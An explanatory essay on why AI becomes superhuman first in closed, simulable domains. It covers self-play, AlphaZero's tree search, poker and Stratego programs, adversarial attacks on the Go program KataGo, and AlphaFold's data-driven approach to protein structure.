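# Why superhuman AI arrives first in closed, simulable domains

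## What makes a domain closed and simulable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) surpassed the best human players of board games long before it could write a passable essay. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals at the East Asian board game Go, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had thought even grandmaster-level play in Go was at least a decade away. Chess and Go both have fixed rules that determine who has won, and a program can easily play millions of practice games.

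A domain is closed if its rules, possible actions and measure of success are fixed and fully stated in advance. It is simulable if someone can write a simulator for it, a program that computes the results of an action, so that a system can practise without acting in the world. The two properties usually go together, because a complete set of rules is most of what a simulator needs. But engineers can simulate the airflow round a wing quite well, even though designing an airliner is far from a closed domain.

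David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that game-playing programs never moved from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended problems, where many things matter at once and nobody has defined them well.

### Training, practice and scoring

The most familiar way to train a program is with examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the right outputs and adjust the program until its outputs match. A Go program can learn this way to predict a professional's next move from records of professional games. But a program that imitates people may end up only about as good as they are. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people produces competence at many tasks but probably not superhuman ability at many of the important ones. This limit depends on where the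 examples come from. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the folded shapes of proteins, learned from laboratory measurements, which can contain information that no expert could have supplied.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward instead of by examples to copy. In Silver's (2015) lecture slides, the program receives a description of its situation (the state) and a single number (the reward) at each step, then takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a new reward. Training teaches the program to choose actions that bring more future reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. Plaat gives the example of a simple neural network that learned to play Atari video games in 2013 using only the pixels on the screen.

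All those trials take place in a simulator. For chess, this is a short piece of code that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. It makes no errors, because there is nothing in chess beyond the rules. An exact simulator also helps a program that doesn't practise. Deep Blue searched through possible continuations and scored the positions it reached using features that human grandmasters had handcrafted (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Such a search works only if the machine can calculate exactly where each move leads.

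In self-play, a system practises by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, so it doesn't need human opponents or records of human games. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, learned chess this way, given only the rules.

Training also needs a way to compute the reward. A verifier is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer or result is correct, as a few lines of code can do for a finished Sudoku grid. A reward that a verifier computes during training is called a verifiable reward. Automatic checking allows a program to practice a great deal. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, and Silver and Sutton report that it generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. For answers that no verifier can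 check, such as the quality of a poem, developers often use a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits what a program can learn, because it cannot earn reward for a better strategy that human raters fail to appreciate.

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a stated task by a stated measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the word to computer play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and also to AlphaFold, on the ground that it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. It also notes that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic. By this definition a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, which is a good reason to state the task and the measure when using the word.

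### What Hassabis, Wei and Karpathy look for

Several AI researchers have described what makes a problem suitable for these methods. On a slide in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis listed three conditions: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function (a number to push up or down), and a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

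A large search space is one of the things that make a problem suitable, even though it also makes the problem hard, because it is the reason to use learning. A computer can solve noughts and crosses by trying every line of play, but Go has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe. Hassabis describes learning a model of the environment, from data or simulation, and using it to guide a search towards promising candidates. The objective determines which candidates are better.

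Jason Wei, another AI researcher, starts from the observation that some answers are much easier to check than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
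3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better, beyond a bare pass or fail.

A packing puzzle, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, has all five. A new diet has almost none of them. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work beforehand. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise.

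His evidence for the "law" is weaker than the name suggests. He observes that most AI benchmarks (standard tests) are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he concedes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the record of solved benchmarks partly reflects what researchers chose to measure. He also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which he says any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so this check doesn't fully meet his low-noise condition.

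Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the shortest list of conditions. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, he says that for an AI to "practice" something, the environment must be resettable (a new attempt can always start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) contrasts the older rule for computing, that hand-written programs automate what people can specify, with trained networks, which automate what people can verify.

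The three lists overlap heavily. Each includes a score that a machine can compute and an easy source of experience, whether a simulator, a fast check run in bulk or an environment that resets. Only Hassabis accepts a large body of existing data as a substitute for practice. Karpathy is alone in making resetting a separate condition, which matters a great deal for tasks where a mistake breaks something. Wei is the most explicit that a solution can pass the check without being good. All three lists are rules of thumb from people who build such systems, and none includes a scoring method that two people could apply independently to a task and expect to agree.

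### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists had asked a similar question about when experience makes people's intuition reliable. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, calls a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known wicked case is a New York hospital physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before the symptoms were obvious. The physician felt patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading it with his hands.

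A later version of the idea, from Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer's *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015), fits machine learning more closely. It separates the setting in which someone learns from the target setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind to the extent that the two match. If they differ systematically, more data of the same sort does not help. For example, a manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test never sees how the others would have performed, so she cannot learn from experience whether the test is any good, however many people she hires.

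A chess program practises and plays in the same setting, whereas a program trained in an approximate simulator is then used in a different one. Hogarth and colleagues recommend simulation as a way to make environments kind, and people who had experienced simulated outcomes gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The benefit depends on the simulation resembling the target setting.

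A kind learning environment need not be closed. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's example of the meteorologist, who soon learns whether her forecast was right even though nobody has written down the full rules of the weather. Whole professions are also hard to label as kind or wicked. The same passage uses the emergency-room physician as an example of a wicked case, whereas Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, as *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* summarises them, counted medicine among the fields where intuition has fairly high validity. A doctor who sets a dislocated shoulder sees the result at once, but she may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

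### Four tasks against the conditions

| Condition | Go | Protein structure prediction | City driving | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge search space | Yes, about 10^170 positions | Yes, about 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein | Yes | Yes, with no complete list of possible actions |
| Clear objective | Yes, win or lose | Yes, distance from the measured structure | Partly: a crash is easy to score, good judgement is not | Partly: profit is a number, but over what period, and at what cost? |
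| Data or accurate simulator | Exact simulator | About 170,000 measured structures | Much data, approximate simulators | Patchy data, no accurate simulator |
| Fast automatic check | Yes | Yes, for structures already in the database | For some errors | Rarely |
| Cheap to reset and repeat | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation | No |
| Feedback | Kind | Kind, for proteins like those in the database | Mixed | Mostly wicked |

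The figures for Go and proteins come from Hassabis. The entries for driving and a company are judgements, and reasonable people would disagree with some of them.

Go meets every condition. Protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, also meets them, but in a different way. Determining a single structure by experiment can take years. Predictions can be checked quickly only because biologists had already done the work of verification, in Wei's terms, by filling a public database with answers over decades of laboratory work.

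Driving gives quick feedback on some skills and slow feedback on others. Hogarth uses steering as an example of immediate feedback, since the car changes direction when the driver turns the wheel. Drivers learn much more slowly whether a habit is dangerous, because most risky manoeuvres end without a crash.

Silver and Sutton list profit, sales, cost and productivity among the signals from which a future system could learn, but these numbers arrive slowly and leave out some outcomes. Hogarth and colleagues note that failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, which makes success look more likely than it is, and that a manager who abandons a new process after a bad start may never find out whether it would have worked. A company also can't rerun the same year with a different decision and compare the results.

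Closure is a property of a task as stated, rather than of a whole field. Within a company, for example, predicting which customers will pay an invoice late has a clear answer, plenty of past cases and an automatic check.

### Three claims to test

The first claim is that AI becomes superhuman in closed, simulable domains before it does so elsewhere. It does not imply that open domains are permanently out of reach. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy, in an April 2026 talk, held that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order. Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because people need a stated measure to call a system superhuman, and closed domains come with one. A system could be better than any human at comforting the bereaved, and nobody would have a way to establish it. The claim is substantive only if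 abundant practice and automatic scoring also make progress faster, as well as easier to see.

The second claim, held by some writers, is that the features that make a domain easy to master also prevent mastery of it from giving much open-world leverage, the ability to turn skill in a domain into money, security, resources or control outside it. A chess program can only make chess moves, and these can't transfer money or open a door. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) contains a related argument under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence". AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, but its play mostly agreed with human theory, and it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries.

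That observation bears more directly on headroom, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. A game that nobody cares about might have enormous headroom but little leverage, while even a slight edge in a financial market can be worth a fortune. Protein structure prediction is some evidence against the strong form of the claim, since Hassabis reports that more than two million researchers have used AlphaFold, but wide use by scientists is not the same as money or control for whoever runs the program.

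The third claim is about reasoning models, which are language models that produce a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on problems such as mathematics and programming. These models could change the pattern in two ways, though whether they will is uncertain. The first is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a system was not trained on. Practice on checkable problems might also improve work that no verifier can check. The second is that some checkable tasks already have effects in the world, so progress on them matters even without transfer. Willison quotes a later remark in which Karpathy credits explicit, verifiable rewards for the progress of AI systems that restructure whole code bases or find and exploit computer vulnerabilities.

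Karpathy is doubtful about transfer. He writes that ability at unverifiable tasks must come from imitation or lucky generalisation, and in the talk that Dubach describes, he said that models "fly" on what their developers included in RL and struggle on what lies outside their training data. Silver and Sutton are more hopeful, and expect RL to reach open-ended problems once systems can act in the world and receive rewards based on what happens there. Their prediction relies on new sources of reward as well as transfer, so success in open-ended work would not by itself show which was responsible.

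## How does self-play produce superhuman play, and where does it stop working?

Self-play is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Its method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for each position a little towards the estimate for the next one, so the result of a game gradually affects the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists backgammon, checkers and Scrabble among the games in which self-play programs had already reached a high level. Those programs all relied on hand-designed features. In Go, earlier self-play networks had reached only a weak amateur level.

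One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves in human experts' games and then improved through reinforcement learning, while another learned to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

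AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network returns a probability P for each possible move and a value v, which estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The method of search is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move in the tree it keeps the network's probability P, the number of times N that it has tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions it reached by playing it. It then repeats the following cycle hundreds of times:

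1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it arrives at a position that is new to the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value v and probabilities for the moves available there. If the game is over, the search uses the real result instead.
3. The search carries the value back along the path, adds one to N for each move it played and recalculates Q. The value switches sign at each turn, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

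The score of a move in step 1 is

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

Here is one selection step with invented numbers. There are three moves, the search has made 100 visits so far (so √ΣN = 10), and c = 1.

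| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.033 |

The search tries B next, even though A has the better average, because it has visited B much less often. If the new position at the end of this path has a value of +0.45 for the player choosing, B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.07 and B still has the highest score. If the value is −0.55 instead, B's average falls to 0.02 and its score to about 0.164, so the next simulation goes back to A.

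In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for every move. The search's recommendation, π, gives each move a probability proportional to its visit count. If A, B and C finish with 200, 580 and 20 visits, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.725 and 0.025. The network had initially rated A well above B, but the search reversed their order.

### Training on the search's own results

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules decide the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the recommendation π and the result z. Training adjusts the weights θ in small steps to reduce the loss

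(z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖²

where p is the network's list of move probabilities. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's recommendation. The last keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

In the example above, suppose v was 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term, using natural logarithms, is 1.06. It would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore pushes the probability of B up from 0.3 towards 0.725. The improved network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

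Self-play could easily end up repeating the same few sequences of moves. To prevent this, the training procedure adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the current position, so that the search may try any move. AlphaGo Zero also chose each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited that move.

### Why the search can teach the network

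The search has access to the exact consequences of each move, which the network lacks. Suppose the network rates a capture highly but fails to account for a strong reply two moves later. Some simulations will reach that reply and return poor values, lowering the capture's average. Training then adjusts the network to rate similar captures lower without any search, so the next search can spend its simulations on problems further ahead.

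Averaging also helps. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which passes the value of each side's best line up the tree, so one badly overrated position can mislead the whole search. Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in AlphaZero's network tend to cancel out because Q is an average over many positions.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its network alone, playing the most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the rating was 5,185. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games, so with a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone would have practically no chance against the full program.

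Nothing in the loop refers to human play, so improvement doesn't have to stop at the human level. It can continue for as long as the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen. To test this, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human moves. It predicted human players' moves and the winners of human games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

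AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to favor variations that professionals had not known. People learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Search also does not guarantee perfect play. It usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, but self-play tests those moves only against opponents from the same training.

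### Games, hours and hardware

The table shows the scale of self-play training. The AlphaZero rows come from the 2017 preprint. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Hardware | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 GPU workers to train the network | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
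| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Same | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 to train the network | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Same | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Same | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

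AlphaGo Master, which started by learning from human games, beat leading professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi.

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, but it used 5,000 chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do the same work. It played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day roughly 12,000 years. It finished in hours because its simulator needed so little compute that thousands of games could run in parallel.

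The preprint's matches allowed each side one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the final version of the work, reports a longer test with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Training in Go took 13 days in the final version and 34 hours in the preprint, so whether AlphaZero mastered all three games within a day or so, as is often claimed, depends on the run.

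Plaat finds it surprising that one design could play all three games, since programmers had previously built a different kind of program for each. The same learning method worked for all three, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that mastered chess had no training in shogi.

### Can a program learn without the rules?

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out what position follows a move. MuZero, the program in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict the effects of its actions instead. One network turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal list of numbers. Another predicts how the list changes after each action. The search runs entirely on these predictions, which need to be good enough to choose actions but don't need to reproduce the screen. MuZero matched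 AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and it set a new state of the art on 57 Atari games, whose rules a programmer can't easily write down for a search to use.

MuZero planned without using the game's rules, but it still learned in an environment that implemented them. That environment returned the correct result of every action, tracked the score and could be restarted as often as necessary. A robot in a kitchen would have to learn its model from far fewer trials.

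### What changes when players hide information?

The value of a position in poker, unlike in chess, depends on how the players got there, because that affects what each player can infer about the other's cards. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, her opponents will learn to fold, and her strong hands will earn little. If she sometimes makes the same bet with a weak hand, they have to call more often, and her strong hands earn more. The value of betting on a strong hand therefore depends on what she would have done with cards she isn't holding, and an AlphaZero-style search has no way to represent this dependence.

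Poker programs look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. A common way to approach an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself, calculates after each hand how much better each alternative action would have done (its "regret"), and chooses actions with high regret more often in future. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017.

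Its successor, Pluribus, played the six-player game in 2019. Pluribus first built a general strategy, or blueprint, by playing against itself, then improved on it during games by looking a few moves ahead, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Computing the blueprint took eight days and cost about $144, according to the Pluribus paper, as quoted in *Let's Read*. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, and that two champions each lost to five copies of Pluribus over 5,000 hands.

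With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that its user won't lose. The blog post *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2023) notes that Pluribus lacks this theoretical guarantee and is judged instead by whether it consistently beats people in practice. Its wins are good evidence of its strength at six-player poker, but they give little reason to expect the same method to work in every game with several players.

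The poker methods also require too much computation when players hide a lot of information. A player in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands, and a program can keep track of all of them. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10^33 ways, which is too many to track. A Stratego program that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 played well but did not surpass the best human players.

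*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the first program to do so, Ataraxos. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran competitor calls the best Stratego player ever.

When players hide information, ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock trains its copy to favour paper, which makes scissors the best choice, and then rock again. To dampen these swings, Ataraxos's training penalises the program for becoming too predictable and limits how much its strategy can change in one update. Both the penalty and the updates shrink as training proceeds, which allows fast progress at first and finer adjustments later.

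Another network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves against each one and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do well. In the match this took a little over a second per move.

Training took 163 million games and one week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this was about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of the 2022 program. Programs trained with the same techniques also beat leading players at a smaller version of Stratego and set new records in the co-operative card game Hanabi.

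Ataraxos weakens the claim that superhuman play requires complete information, but it still depends on the other conditions for a closed domain. Its simulator updates about ten million boards per second. After every practice game, the simulator holds the true identity of each hidden piece, which the guessing network needs to learn from. Sokota and colleagues name negotiations and military conflict as settings with hidden information, but people in those settings may never find out what the other side knew. The researchers' conclusion covers only problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

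### Can self-play cope with a vast choice of actions?

A Go player has at most 361 points where they can place a stone. In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, a player can send any group of units almost anywhere at any moment, and sees only part of the map. AlphaZero begins with random play, which in StarCraft II would almost never assemble a useful army. A program that began this way would have to stumble on a long sequence of sensible actions before it could learn much from the reward for winning.

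DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) got round this by first learning to imitate human games. It then practised in a league of agents with different strategies, including some trained to find its weaknesses. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's public ladder. Imitation gave it sensible strategies that would have been very hard to find from scratch, so AlphaStar is much weaker evidence than AlphaZero for what practice alone can do.

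A recent result suggests that training doesn't always require human games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game with hidden information and a very large number of possible actions. It learned by plain self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first on the public ladder every week for two months.

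Straka and colleagues' result in Generals.io shows that a large set of actions isn't enough by itself to make self-play fail, at least if the simulator is very fast. They could run more than 40 million frames of the game per second on one GPU. Generals.io has far simpler rules than StarCraft II, so the result doesn't show that the same method would master StarCraft II.

### Why do human partners cause trouble?

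In a purely competitive two-player game, a program can aim for a strategy that holds up against any opponent, but in a cooperative game the best action depends on what its partner expects. Two people approaching each other in a corridor can each step to their left or to their right, as long as they both make the same choice. A program that trains with copies of itself can settle on a convention that nobody else shares.

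*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program that scored 240 when it played a co-operative game with itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The partner exploited the program's assumption that the two would always move round each other clockwise, rather than simply sabotaging the game. This partner came from a search for a bad match, so an average human would probably do better, but the high self-play score did not reveal the problem.

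In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and hardly anyone succeeds without allies. To play the version without messages between players, Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network on more than 150,000 human games before using self-play (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue that self-play alone isn't enough where success requires co-operation with people (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022).

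Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people. They then trained a program to choose actions that earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing from what the imitation network would do. A heavy penalty produces a good imitation of people, while a light one lets the program drift towards its own conventions. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than every participant who played more than two games.

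Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, played the full game with negotiation. It combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on messages from human games, and it finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game in an online league. Human data gave both programs information about how people behave that no amount of self-play could have produced. For the same reason, the Hanabi record mentioned earlier, which was set among copies of one program, doesn't establish that the program would play well with a stranger.

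### How can amateurs beat a superhuman Go program?

A program can also fail in a game that satisfies every condition for self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its weights.

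The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. Its success could be due to a quirk of the rules, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

In the second attack, which is harder to dismiss, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the adversary won 97% of games. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer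 hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary plays badly by normal standards. It beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. Humans can exploit KataGo's weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

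KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own defence, with more of these practice positions. The second was a nine-round arms race: in each round, a new adversary attacked KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives results for the first two.

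| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Searching about 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play, so every program in the table was well above that level. The 91% result came from a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. A person who has seen one variation can easily defend against the next, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

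The defences did make the programs harder to beat when they searched more, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might mean attacks take too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues are less optimistic and expect a robust Go program to need significant design changes. Because the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play itself is a cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes. It learns against one kind of opponent and then plays against any kind, which is the mismatch between learning and target settings that Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer warned about.

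It is unclear how far this vulnerability extends beyond Go, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other researchers had already used a similar method to beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games, but also at Go. Ataraxos held up well against a champion who had three weeks to look for a weakness and was offered a cash bonus for every win. However, they played only twenty games, which is a much less thorough search than an adversary makes in training, and professionals had also used KataGo for years before anyone found the ring.

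## Was protein folding solved in the same way as Go?

AlphaFold learned quite differently from AlphaGo, although a common account presents it as AlphaGo's method applied to biology. That account stems from the timing. Hassabis says in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that DeepMind began working on protein folding almost as soon as its team returned from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. AlphaFold 2, the version that made structure prediction reliable in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades and from evolutionary records of related proteins. It did not learn by self-play or practise in a simulator. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) points out that DeepMind had not used reinforcement learning in any version of AlphaFold it had made public.

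### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself in a test tube, so the sequence can be enough to determine the shape. Reading a sequence is far cheaper than measuring a structure. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, biologists knew billions of sequences but the structures of only about 100,000 distinct proteins.

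Predicting a protein's final shape is a different problem from explaining how the protein reaches it. Bouatta and colleagues cite an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10^52 years to find its shape by random search, yet most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. AlphaFold predicts the shape without explaining the speed. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton found the principles behind them. "Solving protein folding" usually means solving the prediction problem, and only for single proteins with a stable shape.

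### Why didn't researchers simulate folding?

An approach closer to AlphaZero's would have been to simulate the protein's atoms and let the chain fold. Quantum mechanics describes how the atoms behave, but no computer can solve its equations for a whole protein in water. Researchers instead use molecular dynamics, which approximates the forces between atoms and moves them in tiny steps according to Newton's laws. Each step typically covers one or two femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes roughly a trillion steps. Bouatta and colleagues report that even on purpose-built computers, these simulations had folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids.

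John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, knew this approach well. He had spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research, which designs such computers, before turning to machine-learning methods that need less computing power.

Accuracy was also a problem. Jumper and colleagues note that the physics of proteins is hard to model precisely enough, and that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. Unlike a chess simulator, even the best folding simulators were approximate and extremely slow.

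### Clues from evolution

Evolution provided clues to a protein's shape that didn't require simulating the physics. The same protein usually exists in many species, with small differences in sequence. Suppose the 12th and 85th amino acids in a chain touch when it folds. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

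To look for such patterns, programs arrange related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. Two columns that vary together suggest that two amino acids are close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

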